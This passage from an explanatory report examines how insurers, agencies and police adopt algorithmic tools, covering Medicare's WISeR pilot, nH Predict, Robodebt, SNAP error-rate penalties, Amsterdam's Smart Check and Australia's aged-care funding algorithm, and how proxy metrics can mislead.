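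These delays probably have more to do with the hurried launch than with the payment terms. A company earns nothing by leaving a request unanswered, and late decisions lower its quality score. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Innovaccer had the same financial incentive to deny care as the other companies, so that incentive doesn't determine everything a company does.

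The records on Virtix Health, the company covering Washington, are more worrying, because it denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* puts one Washington contractor's approval rate at 47% up to 30 March, while Medicare Advantage plans approved about 94% of requests in 2023. The comparison is rough, because CMS chose the pilot's services for their risk of waste and some denials may have been for missing paperwork. But Hanson reports that on 17 March CMS told Virtix that doctors had complained, that some decision letters were blank or unfinished, and that the pattern of denials made CMS doubt whether Virtix was following the pilot's guidance. EFF says CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan.

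One of the patients affected was Richard Badalamente, an 88-year-old who cares for his wife. He had been getting steroid injections since 2014, and each one usually relieved his back pain for about two years. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that Badalamente's doctor sent Virtix a request in early February and Virtix denied it. Over the next two months, he went from a cane to two canes to a walker. Virtix eventually approved the injection, and he had it in late April.

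Under the payment rules, Virtix would have earned nothing from that denial because it reversed its decision, but the rules don't compensate the patient for the wait. A hospital association in Washington surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

Virtix told Fu that it decides requests within "a few days", and that delays can occur when doctors leave out documents or are slow to appeal. CMS had said earlier in the year that it was monitoring the pilot and would take "corrective action" if the pilot created inappropriate barriers to care. The letters show that CMS intervened within weeks, but not how many patients lost care they needed.

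Congress has not stopped the pilot. In May, its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would bar federal spending on the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A temporary spending law then left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill will give opponents another chance to cut off its funding.

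### UnitedHealth and Cigna

A private insurer has a similar incentive even if it pays no one a share of savings, because it keeps the money when it refuses a claim. In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, three of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, disproportionately denied requests for post-acute care, such as care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. CEPR cites the report's record of a March 2022 meeting at which CVS considered requiring fewer prior authorisations but judged the financial losses "too large to move forward".

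nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary, estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care by comparing them with past patients. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported, based on internal documents, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Using the forecast as a target in this way will send some patients home too soon, even if it is accurate on average. For example, if similar patients stayed for 16 days on average, but some needed 10 days and others 25, keeping everyone close to 16 would cut care short for those who needed 25.

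The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement, and that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the tool's error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. In February 2025, the judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed and dismissed the others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

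The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged claims for tests or procedures that Cigna didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then rejected those claims in batches. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for routine procedures.

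Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, but the denials weren't necessarily wrong, since some mismatches need no medical judgement. Patients who sued in California allege that Cigna's plans promised them a doctor's decision and that they didn't get one. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of that case go ahead, again without ruling on the facts. Cigna used PxDx on bills for care patients had already received, so a wrongful denial left them with a debt, whereas a wrongful denial under WISeR or of further nursing care can leave them without treatment.

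### Klarna's customer-service assistant

A company can also choose a poor target when its own customers bear the consequences. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents and resolved customers' problems in under two minutes, down from 11.

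Savings and speed measure throughput, the number of cases handled in a given time or for a given cost. The average time per case can fall even when difficult cases go badly. Suppose 90 customers ask when a payment is due and each gets an answer in one minute, while ten others dispute a charge and give up after five minutes with nothing resolved. The average conversation lasts 1.4 minutes, and it would have been longer if those ten had kept trying.

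Besides speed, Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, which suggests that the chatbot solved many people's problems. But the company was assessing its own product, and we could still learn little about the difficult conversations from averages over all of them.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, but kept the chatbot for routine questions. It had a commercial reason to correct itself, because a shopper who can't get a charge fixed can pay another way next time, while a Medicare patient in Washington can't take his request to a different review company.

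## Why do public agencies and police forces adopt these tools?

A public agency doesn't lose customers when it buys a poor tool, so other pressures shape what it buys. One common pressure is having more work than its staff can do. American states are using AI to reduce caseloads in welfare programmes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that AI had helped the department review 17,500 food-aid cases in three months. He called this a "massive improvement" on what a person or team could do in a year. Police forces are short of staff time too, and Avon and Somerset Police in England began using predictive tools after budget cuts.

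Officials also know that people decide similar cases differently, as the bail research found with judges. In the 2025 fiscal year, food-aid payment errors ranged from 2.5% of benefits in South Dakota to 23% in Alaska, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. Software applies the same test to every case, which is an advantage if the test is sound but repeats the mistake across the whole caseload if it isn't.

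Politicians want less fraud and waste, which helps explain Medicare's WISeR pilot and the British model for choosing which benefit claims to review. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) analysed data from 29 state agencies and said it had found at least $3 billion a year of "potential fraud, waste, and abuse" in food aid. It was still working with the states to verify the flagged cases.

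Vendors use these pressures to sell their products. The software company SAS tells states that its tool for checking food-aid payments has gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have". Nevada and West Virginia have bought it. An agency may reasonably prefer a tool that others already use, but their experience is useful evidence only if they measured whether the tool worked.

When someone else pays for a tool, an agency may not have to consider its cost. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its crime-prediction software for free (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*). British police forces will get AI tools from a government-funded centre.

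### The payment error rate in American food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps, helped about 36 million people buy food in July 2026. The federal government pays for the benefits, while states decide who qualifies and how much each household gets. A state that overpays is therefore mostly spending federal money. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025, requires states with high error rates to pay part of the benefits from October 2027.

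In *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt, But Necessary Tool* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports the change. It argues that states can do better than the 10.62% error rate they recorded in 2025, because the national rate averaged 6.6% from 2017 to 2019.

To estimate the rate, states review about 50,000 cases a year between them, and USDA rechecks about half, according to Fox 5 New York's *USDA*. The calculation is:

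payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ benefits issued

The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments. In 2025, overpayments were 9.28% of benefits and underpayments were 1.33%, which together came to $10.1 billion. Most were honest mistakes, often by officials, so the rate doesn't measure fraud.

The law turns a state's rate into a bill as follows.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in this range in 2025 |
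|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to under 13.33% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | None at first | 6 |

For the first year, a state can use its error rate from either 2025 or 2026. A state that issues $1 billion of benefits a year would owe $50 million at a rate of 6.1% and nothing at 5.9%, even though the two rates differ by only $2 million in errors. Because the rate is estimated from a sample, it can cross a threshold by luck. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that states' bills will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone.

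The delay for the worst performers can give states a reason not to lower their error rates. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may now owe about $100 million, which it could have postponed if its rate had stayed high. Florida's 2025 rate of 12.97% would cost it about $900 million. Its unofficial rate for 2026 had risen to 14.61% by May, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). If the final figure stays above 13.33%, Florida can postpone paying until the 2030 fiscal year.

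### What the error rate leaves out

The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, so it doesn't count families that a state wrongly rejects or cuts off, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) explains.

Suppose a state issues $100 million in benefits, of which $9 million is in error. Households with irregular wages receive $20 million of the total and account for $4 million of the errors, because their income is hard to track. The state then asks them for so much paperwork that they all drop out. It now issues $80 million with $5 million in error, so its error rate falls from 9% to 6.25% and its bill falls from $10 million to $4 million. The state looks more accurate, even though most of the families who left may have been eligible.

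According to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, states made at least one mistake in 44.5% of the cases where they refused, ended or suspended benefits in 2023. Many of these mistakes were in the letter or the procedure, but the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. The 2025 law doesn't charge states for these errors.

A state can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Utah's 2025 payment error rate of 5.54% was low enough to avoid any charge, but in 2024 the state made mistakes in 67% of its refusals, terminations and suspensions, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). South Dakota did well on both, with rates of 2.5% and 7%, so states don't have to choose between them.

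Arizona's SNAP payment error rate fell from 10.80% to a preliminary 6.48% in 2026, according to *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Turman, 2026). If that figure holds, the state will pay 5% of benefit costs rather than 15%. But the number of Arizonans receiving SNAP fell by about half, or nearly 500,000 people, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance for millions*. Michelle Flowers, a mother of four, said it took her eight months to get her benefits back after they lapsed.

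Arizona had tightened its checks while short of staff, and the new law had also extended work requirements, so the cost-sharing rule doesn't explain the whole fall. Turman, who supports the rule, reports lower preliminary error rates in 38 states and credits staffing, wage checks and case reviews. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the payment error rate alone can't show how much came from better decisions and how much from eligible people leaving the program.

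Nationally, about 5.5 million people left SNAP in the year after the law passed, far more than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the cost-sharing rule, says the rule is the most likely reason the drop was larger than expected (republished by Truthout as *SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO’s Estimates*). The agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, credits a better economy and less fraud, according to Moynihan's *How the new Democratic Congress can ensure Americans have enough to eat*.

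### The AI systems states are buying

AI tools look cheap next to the charges agencies are threatened with. Nevada had an error rate of 6.22% and faced a charge of $52 million, according to SAS (2026). It spent about $1 million on the SAS tool, which scores each case's risk from the likelihood of an error and the money at stake. Even a 2% chance of avoiding the charge would be worth that price, so Nevada didn't need strong evidence that the tool worked before buying it.

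SAS reports that in the first two months, caseworkers using the tool found $130,000 a month in overpayments. A $52 million charge implies that Nevada issues about $87 million of benefits a month, so the overpayments were about 0.15% of the total. Nevada needs to lower its error rate by just over 0.22 percentage points, and correcting those cases could achieve about two thirds of that reduction if the official reviewers would have counted them all as errors. The state says the tool hasn't led to wrongful denials or delays.

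Michigan's system, MiCARA, checks claims for errors before a caseworker approves them. Catching errors early can also help families, because states have to recover overpayments from them later. Knezek said the system had caught more than $150,000 of potential errors. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links that total to about 1,500 reviews, while Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, links it to all 17,500, so the average per case is either about $100 or less than $9.

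Neither figure gives the tool's precision, and Blake reports that Michigan hasn't disclosed how often it wrongly flags a case. The state says caseworkers remain responsible for every decision. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. It also wants to know whether Michigan obtained federal approval.

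Republican leaders in Florida added $4 million for an AI contract shortly before they finalised the state budget, according to Garcia in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families*. The legislature wrote the main requirement, that the vendor be able to use machine learning for "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations". It gave the welfare department until 1 September to hire a vendor, and the department signed a contract on 11 September. The rise in Florida's error rate up to May came before the contract, so it can't be used to judge the AI.

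The legislature also ordered monthly reports on the error rate, which will not show wrongful denials. States could use similar software to look for eligible families they have turned away, but the cost-sharing rule gives them no financial reason to do so.

### How American cities buy AI

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. In a full competition, the city writes a request for proposals that sets out what it needs. City employees score the vendors' replies on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then ask the best few for a demonstration. Cities also check software for security and ease of use, but these checks usually don't cover whether its predictions are valid. In one chatbot purchase, nobody discussed the risk that it would give wrong answers.

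No common rule requires vendors to supply particular performance figures. Some cities use a factsheet from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, to request details of training data, test conditions and results. Vendors often refused to provide such details, citing intellectual property, and several withheld accuracy figures for different demographic groups. The figures they did provide came from their own test data, so cities couldn't easily compare products. Jennifer, a privacy manager, said her department didn't know what value of R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model explains, would be good enough.

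Cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a system, so it was difficult to test one independently before buying it. After the purchase, vendors often provided no evaluation. One city had to devise its own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor neither shared results nor explained how to assess it. Many of the cities' employees thought vendors should evaluate their own systems, but a vendor has little reason to publish results that might drive away a customer.

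Johnson and colleagues conclude that most of the cities' AI never goes through a full competitive bidding process. Employees can buy cheap tools with a city payment card or use free ones, and a city can "piggyback" on another government's contract without renegotiating the terms. Vendors also add AI features to software the city already has. One procurement director said that spending thresholds help the city concentrate on its riskiest projects. But price is a poor measure of risk, since even a free transcription tool can expose residents' private information.

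Three of the seven cities had set up separate AI reviews, which can cover free and cheap tools. In one city, an IT director refused to buy a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers lacked the power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. Employees of smaller cities were more likely to feel unprepared, so the typical American city may be less careful than these seven.

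Federal agencies have their own rules for using AI. The Biden administration set governance requirements in a memo, which the Trump administration has since revoked.

### Britain's national programme for police AI

In January 2026, the British government announced a £115 million national centre for police AI. It launched in June as PoliceAI, with a smaller confirmed budget of £75 million over three years, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. About 50 staff will find, test and roll out tools for the 43 police forces in England and Wales. A central team can spare each force from testing the same products. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the civil-liberties group Liberty, cites a count of more than 70 AI tools already in use.

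The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, hosts the centre. According to the College's *National innovation landscape*, the centre's plans include a laboratory to build and test AI tools. They also include a public register of the AI tools that forces use. The College described a similar process for its earlier Centre for Police Productivity, which was to develop tactics with forces, then test and share them.

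Ministers expect PoliceAI to free about six million hours of police time a year by 2028, according to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year*. PoliceAI will first test tools that help officers sort, summarise and disclose digital evidence. Up to ten forces will run pilots during 2026–27, and the government plans to extend the tools to all forces in 2027.

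The government promises independent tests for accuracy and bias, and said in January that tools would have to meet "strict standards" before going to every force. But its launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, sets no minimum for accuracy, time saved or effect on investigations in the pilots. It also gives the year of the national rollout before the pilots have produced results. Bad results could still delay the rollout, but officials would then have to abandon a public timetable.

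To show what is possible, the government cites a kidnapping case in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours and the suspect pleaded guilty early. That saves a lot of time, and few officers would want to watch the footage themselves. But one successful case doesn't show how often the software misses something. Police also have to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and the software would save just as much time if it overlooked that evidence. A pilot could test this by having officers review a sample of the same material without seeing the software's results.

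Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, argues that forces shouldn't have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new technology. Cardoso agrees that waiting each time would be impractical, but she wants general rules that cover new tools as they arrive. She also wants the government to fund a force's new technology only if the force can show that the technology is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights.

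## What happens when benefit agencies flag fraud and set care by algorithm?

Years before American states began buying AI to check SNAP payments, Australia automated its search for overpaid benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used no machine learning. The government compared tax records with the income people had reported to the benefits agency, divided their annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight, and billed them for the apparent overpayments.

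### Robodebt's averaging error

Australians on working-age benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office usually held only the total an employer had paid them over the year. If that total was higher than the earnings a person had reported, the welfare agency could spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, recalculate the benefit and claim back the difference.

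Suppose a woman earns A$15,600 in the first half of a year, or A$1,200 a fortnight. She then loses her job, earns nothing in the second half and claims a benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$600 for every fortnight.

| Each fortnight | First half, working | Second half, unemployed |
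|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$1,200 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$600 | A$600 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$300 | A$300 |

She now seems to have received A$250 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a bill for A$3,250. But she reported her earnings correctly and received exactly what the rules allowed. By the same reasoning, the agency would have owed her A$300 for each fortnight in the first half of the year, but it recalculated only the fortnights in which she had claimed.

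Averaging annual income over fortnights gives the right figure for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year. Annual income was therefore a poor proxy for fortnightly income even before anyone optimised for it or tried to game it.

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but they usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask an employer for payroll records. Robodebt removed most of that work by asking the person to explain the mismatch. Someone who didn't reply, or who no longer had years-old payslips, could get a debt based on the average. This reversed the burden of proof, because the law required the government to establish that a debt existed before demanding payment.

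This also distorted the savings figure, because a person who had moved house and never saw the letter added as much to it as someone who had hidden a job.

The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 found that people had paid about A$751 million, although TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives A$1.76 billion as the amount recovered. Under that settlement, the government refunded what it had collected, dropped about A$400 million more in demands and paid A$112 million in compensation, an average of about A$280 each for 400,000 people.

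A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it had contributed to at least three suicides. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging would need new legislation, and that the proposal put to cabinet the next year did not mention this. The claimants used the new evidence to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, which is more than the government claimed from people under the scheme.

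HMRC's Child Benefit checks went wrong through carelessness, but Robodebt also involved deliberate deception. In its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. In 2015, one had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the cabinet proposal. In 2017, the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. A more accurate formula would have prevented many false debts, but it wouldn't have made officials pass on legal advice they had already received.

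### South Africa, Michigan and the Netherlands

South Africa pays a small monthly grant, introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic, to adults with almost no income. To find out who qualifies, the social security agency, Sassa, asks banks how much money has come into each applicant's account. Deposits are easy to count but are a poor proxy for income. If a man's sister sends him R700 to buy groceries for the family, his account shows R700 coming in, although he has earned nothing.

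The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that campaigns for wider income support, judged 54% of the exclusions based on bank checks to be wrong, according to Business Day, a South African newspaper. Some of the databases were out of date. Even accurate data could mislead, because a one-off payment can push someone over the limit for a single month. The 54% figure covers only people the agency excluded, so it doesn't measure how many ineligible people the checks missed.

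Since 2025, the National Treasury has also required stricter checks on people who already receive social grants, and it made part of Sassa's funding depend on carrying them out. It expects to save R3 billion. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the institute, doubts this because the 70,000 grants that Sassa cancelled in the 2025/26 financial year save only about R500 million a year. She says most were cancelled because people didn't complete a review, and that some of those people couldn't afford the journey or never received the notice. As with Robodebt's unanswered letters, each of these cancellations counts as money saved whether or not the person was eligible.

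Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a fraud-detection system called MiDAS in 2013. It spread three months' wages evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's pay, so people appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. It could also treat an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, and the penalty for fraud was four times the disputed amount. According to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an audit found that 93% of the system's flags were wrong, and the state paid $20 million. The audit covered about 22,000 cases that the software had decided without any human involvement.

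In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. It used a risk model to choose some applications for checking, and the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Officials also applied an all-or-nothing rule: a family that couldn't document a small part of its own contribution might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model helps explain who came under suspicion, but the repayment rule probably did more to ruin families, because it turned small errors into debts of tens of thousands of euros.

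### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe its attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city's model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and flagged those to investigate further. Caseworkers already made that choice by hand, and staff would still investigate each flagged application. Because the check came before the first payment, any error it caught would not lead to a debt.

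The city used an explainable boosting machine, which in its simplest form adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the applicant:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

For example, if x₁ is the value of someone's assets, f₁ is a curve, learned from past cases, that shows how much each level of assets raises or lowers the score. Staff can look at every curve to see why the model flagged a person. Smart Check used 15 such facts, including earlier benefit claims. The city left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcode, which can reveal a lot about a person's background.

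The label came from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the records could reflect their prejudices even though the model never saw anyone's nationality. To test for this, the city compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. The first version made this mistake more often with non-Dutch applicants than with Dutch ones.

To correct it, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. A common version of this method weights each kind of case by the share of records it would have if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In this invented example, 40% of past investigations concerned people without Dutch nationality, and half of all investigations found a problem.

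| Past investigations | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch, problem found | 25% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Non-Dutch, no problem | 15% | 20% | 1.33 |
| Dutch, problem found | 25% | 30% | 1.20 |
| Dutch, no problem | 35% | 30% | 0.86 |

The model then learns as if investigators had found problems in half the cases from each group. This correction is sound if the original difference arose because officials looked harder at migrants. If the groups really did differ, the correction makes errors more equal between them but the model somewhat less accurate.

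Reweighting worked on the old data, so in 2023 the city ran a pilot of about three months on real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. One probable reason is that the correction was calculated on training records that covered only people whom caseworkers had picked out, while the pilot covered everyone who applied.

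Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. If it had been much better, another attempt to correct its bias might have been worthwhile. The city ended the project late in 2023 after spending about €500,000.

One city's pilot can't prove that a fair fraud model is impossible, and a model trained on randomly chosen applications might do better. Unlike Australia and Michigan, Amsterdam compared its tool with the existing process before relying on it. Benefit recipients on the city's Participation Council had doubted that the city should be spending its money on detecting fraud, and testing the tool for bias could not resolve that objection.

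### The Universal Credit model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is still testing its machine-learning model for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review. The department reports that its existing reviews saved £1.7 billion, and the Administrative Fairness Lab reports that 21% of them find a payment error, though both figures leave out a lot.

The department describes the £1.7 billion as incorrect payments it has prevented. Such a figure depends partly on how long the errors would otherwise have lasted. Correcting an overpayment of £50 a month saves £600 if it would have continued for a year and £1,200 if it would have continued for two. The total also omits the effort of claimants who had to find documents to prove that nothing was wrong. If an eligible person loses the benefit because they didn't send those documents, the stopped payments may also look like a saving.

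The 21% figure doesn't reflect the size of the errors, since a review that finds a £5 mistake counts the same as one that finds a £5,000 fraud. It also needs to be compared with the rate at which reviewers would find errors in claims chosen at random. If that rate is 20%, the current selection is almost useless, but if it is only 5%, the selection is about four times as good as chance. The department could find out by giving reviewers some claims chosen by the model and others drawn at random, without telling them which are which.

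A fair test would also have to count mistakes that leave claimants with too little. The department overpaid £9.5 billion across all benefits in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its spending on them, according to *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a summary of a report by MPs on the Public Accounts Committee. Officials' mistakes led to underpayments of £1.2 billion, and people missed out on another £3.7 billion because they hadn't reported a change, such as a worsening disability. Together these come to about half the amount overpaid. A model used to find overpayments won't help these people, though the same records might help staff find them.

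The committee said that the department's work on the causes of fraud and error had concentrated on claimants rather than officials. That focus could affect which cases are labelled as claimant error in a model's training data, as well as what the model is built to find. Because of flawed guidance, the department wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid carer's allowance, and it pursued some of them for the money. Carer's allowance is separate from Universal Credit, but the example shows how an official's mistake can be recorded as a claimant's error. A model trained on such records would learn to flag similar people.

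The Administrative Fairness Lab says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A group can be flagged more often because its claims contain more errors, so the disparity doesn't prove that the tools were wrong about these people. The department could settle this by publishing how often reviews of flagged claims find nothing wrong in each group.

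In response to these concerns, the department said a member of staff will always decide the outcome of a review and that it will support vulnerable people during the review. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the trial must meet existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly, IBTimes UK reports. The department also says it must keep some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system.

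The department can reasonably keep secret the details that would help a fraudster avoid a flag, but it needn't keep the results secret. Staff can correct only some of the tool's mistakes. A caseworker can close a pointless review, but only after the claimant has gone through it. The department's Housing Benefit algorithm is a reason for caution, because its precision halved after the pilot even though staff made the decisions there too.

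### How Australia sets care at home

Algorithms also decide how much help some people get. On 1 November 2025, Australia began Support at Home, a programme that pays for nursing, cleaning, personal care and other services that let older people stay out of a nursing home. Each person who needs continuing help gets one of eight funding levels, which at the start ranged from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. The subsidy rates rose in October 2026, and ten per cent of each budget goes to managing the person's care, according to the Australian health department's *Funding for Support at Home*.

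An assessor visits or calls the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The questions cover everyday activities such as washing and dressing, and also memory, mood, frailty and medical conditions, according to the department's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report 2023* (2024). The assessor may also use some of 11 clinically validated tests. One algorithm turns the results into a funding level, and another rates how urgently the person needs help. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the method for setting the funding level as a "rules-based algorithm".

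To work out those rules, the designers needed a label for how much care people required. A fraud investigator can eventually establish what someone earned, but no record shows how much help an 85-year-old woman with arthritis ought to have had. The designers used experts' scores of how much support people needed. Past spending would have been a poor measure of need, because 293,000 people had left A$4.2 billion unspent under the previous programme, or about A$14,000 each. Some didn't need the money, while others couldn't find a care worker or were saving in case they became more ill. A model trained on spending would have repeated the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the American care-management tool.

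That was probably the better choice, but a model trained on experts' scores can at best reproduce their opinions. It can also use only the information recorded on the form. If a woman's husband does all her lifting and is about to have an operation, an expert who knows this may recommend more help, but an algorithm can't take it into account unless the form has a question about it.

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a trial between April and July 2023 and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The review appears in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of papers released under freedom of information law. Assessors had used the tests for incontinence and for depression in old age with fewer than 3% of participants each, or fewer than about 660 people. This was probably because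 few people met the conditions for taking them, but it left little data on those who did. Assessors also rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

Taylor Fry considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding decisions. Its task did not include checking the model or judging whether the algorithm would be good enough to replace those decisions. Taylor Fry advised that a system intended to set funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's money, and urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

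### The removal of the assessors' override

Before November 2025, an assessor used clinical judgement to place each person at one of four levels. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing learned the government had decided, in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, to take this power away. Assessors can still override the tool's result to recommend certain kinds of short-term care or a nursing home, but the department told them not to do this to move someone between levels, such as from level 3 to level 4.

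The department's main argument is that the algorithm is consistent. It says the algorithm allocates limited money according to clinical need, so two people with the same answers get the same level wherever they live. This is an advantage if assessors are as inconsistent as the judges in the bail research.

But consistency is only part of accuracy. Statisticians divide a set of judgements' average squared error into two parts:

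average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the judgements are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they scatter. Suppose a man needs level 5 care. Of ten assessors, three would give him level 4, four level 5 and three level 6. Their bias is 0 and their variance is 0.6, so their average squared error is 0.6. An algorithm that always gives him level 4 has no variance, but its bias is −1, so its average squared error is 1, which is worse than the assessors' despite its consistency. If it always gave him level 5, its error would be 0.

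The result is also only as consistent as the answers assessors enter. An assessor who believes a client needs more help but can't change the level may start to describe the client's difficulties as more severe. Other assessors won't, so some of the variation the government wanted to remove would return in a form that is harder to see.

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, has also defended the change on cost. He pointed to the billions left unspent under the old programme and said returning the decision to assessors could cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Kathy Eagar, who led the design of Australia's funding model for nursing homes, and Paul Sadler, a former head of a care provider, reject both points in Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. They say the minister has not backed up his cost estimate and that nobody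 knows how much of the unspent money went to people who didn't need it.

The estimate, if right, implies that assessors would put many people at higher levels than the algorithm does. That could be because assessors are too generous or because the algorithm is too strict. The cost would be the same either way, so the estimate doesn't show that the algorithm is right. The algorithm was also built to match experts' scores, so the government needs to explain why it trusts clinical judgement for that purpose but not in individual cases. It could reasonably answer that an average over many experts is steadier than one assessor, but only a check of the algorithm's results would show whether that holds here.

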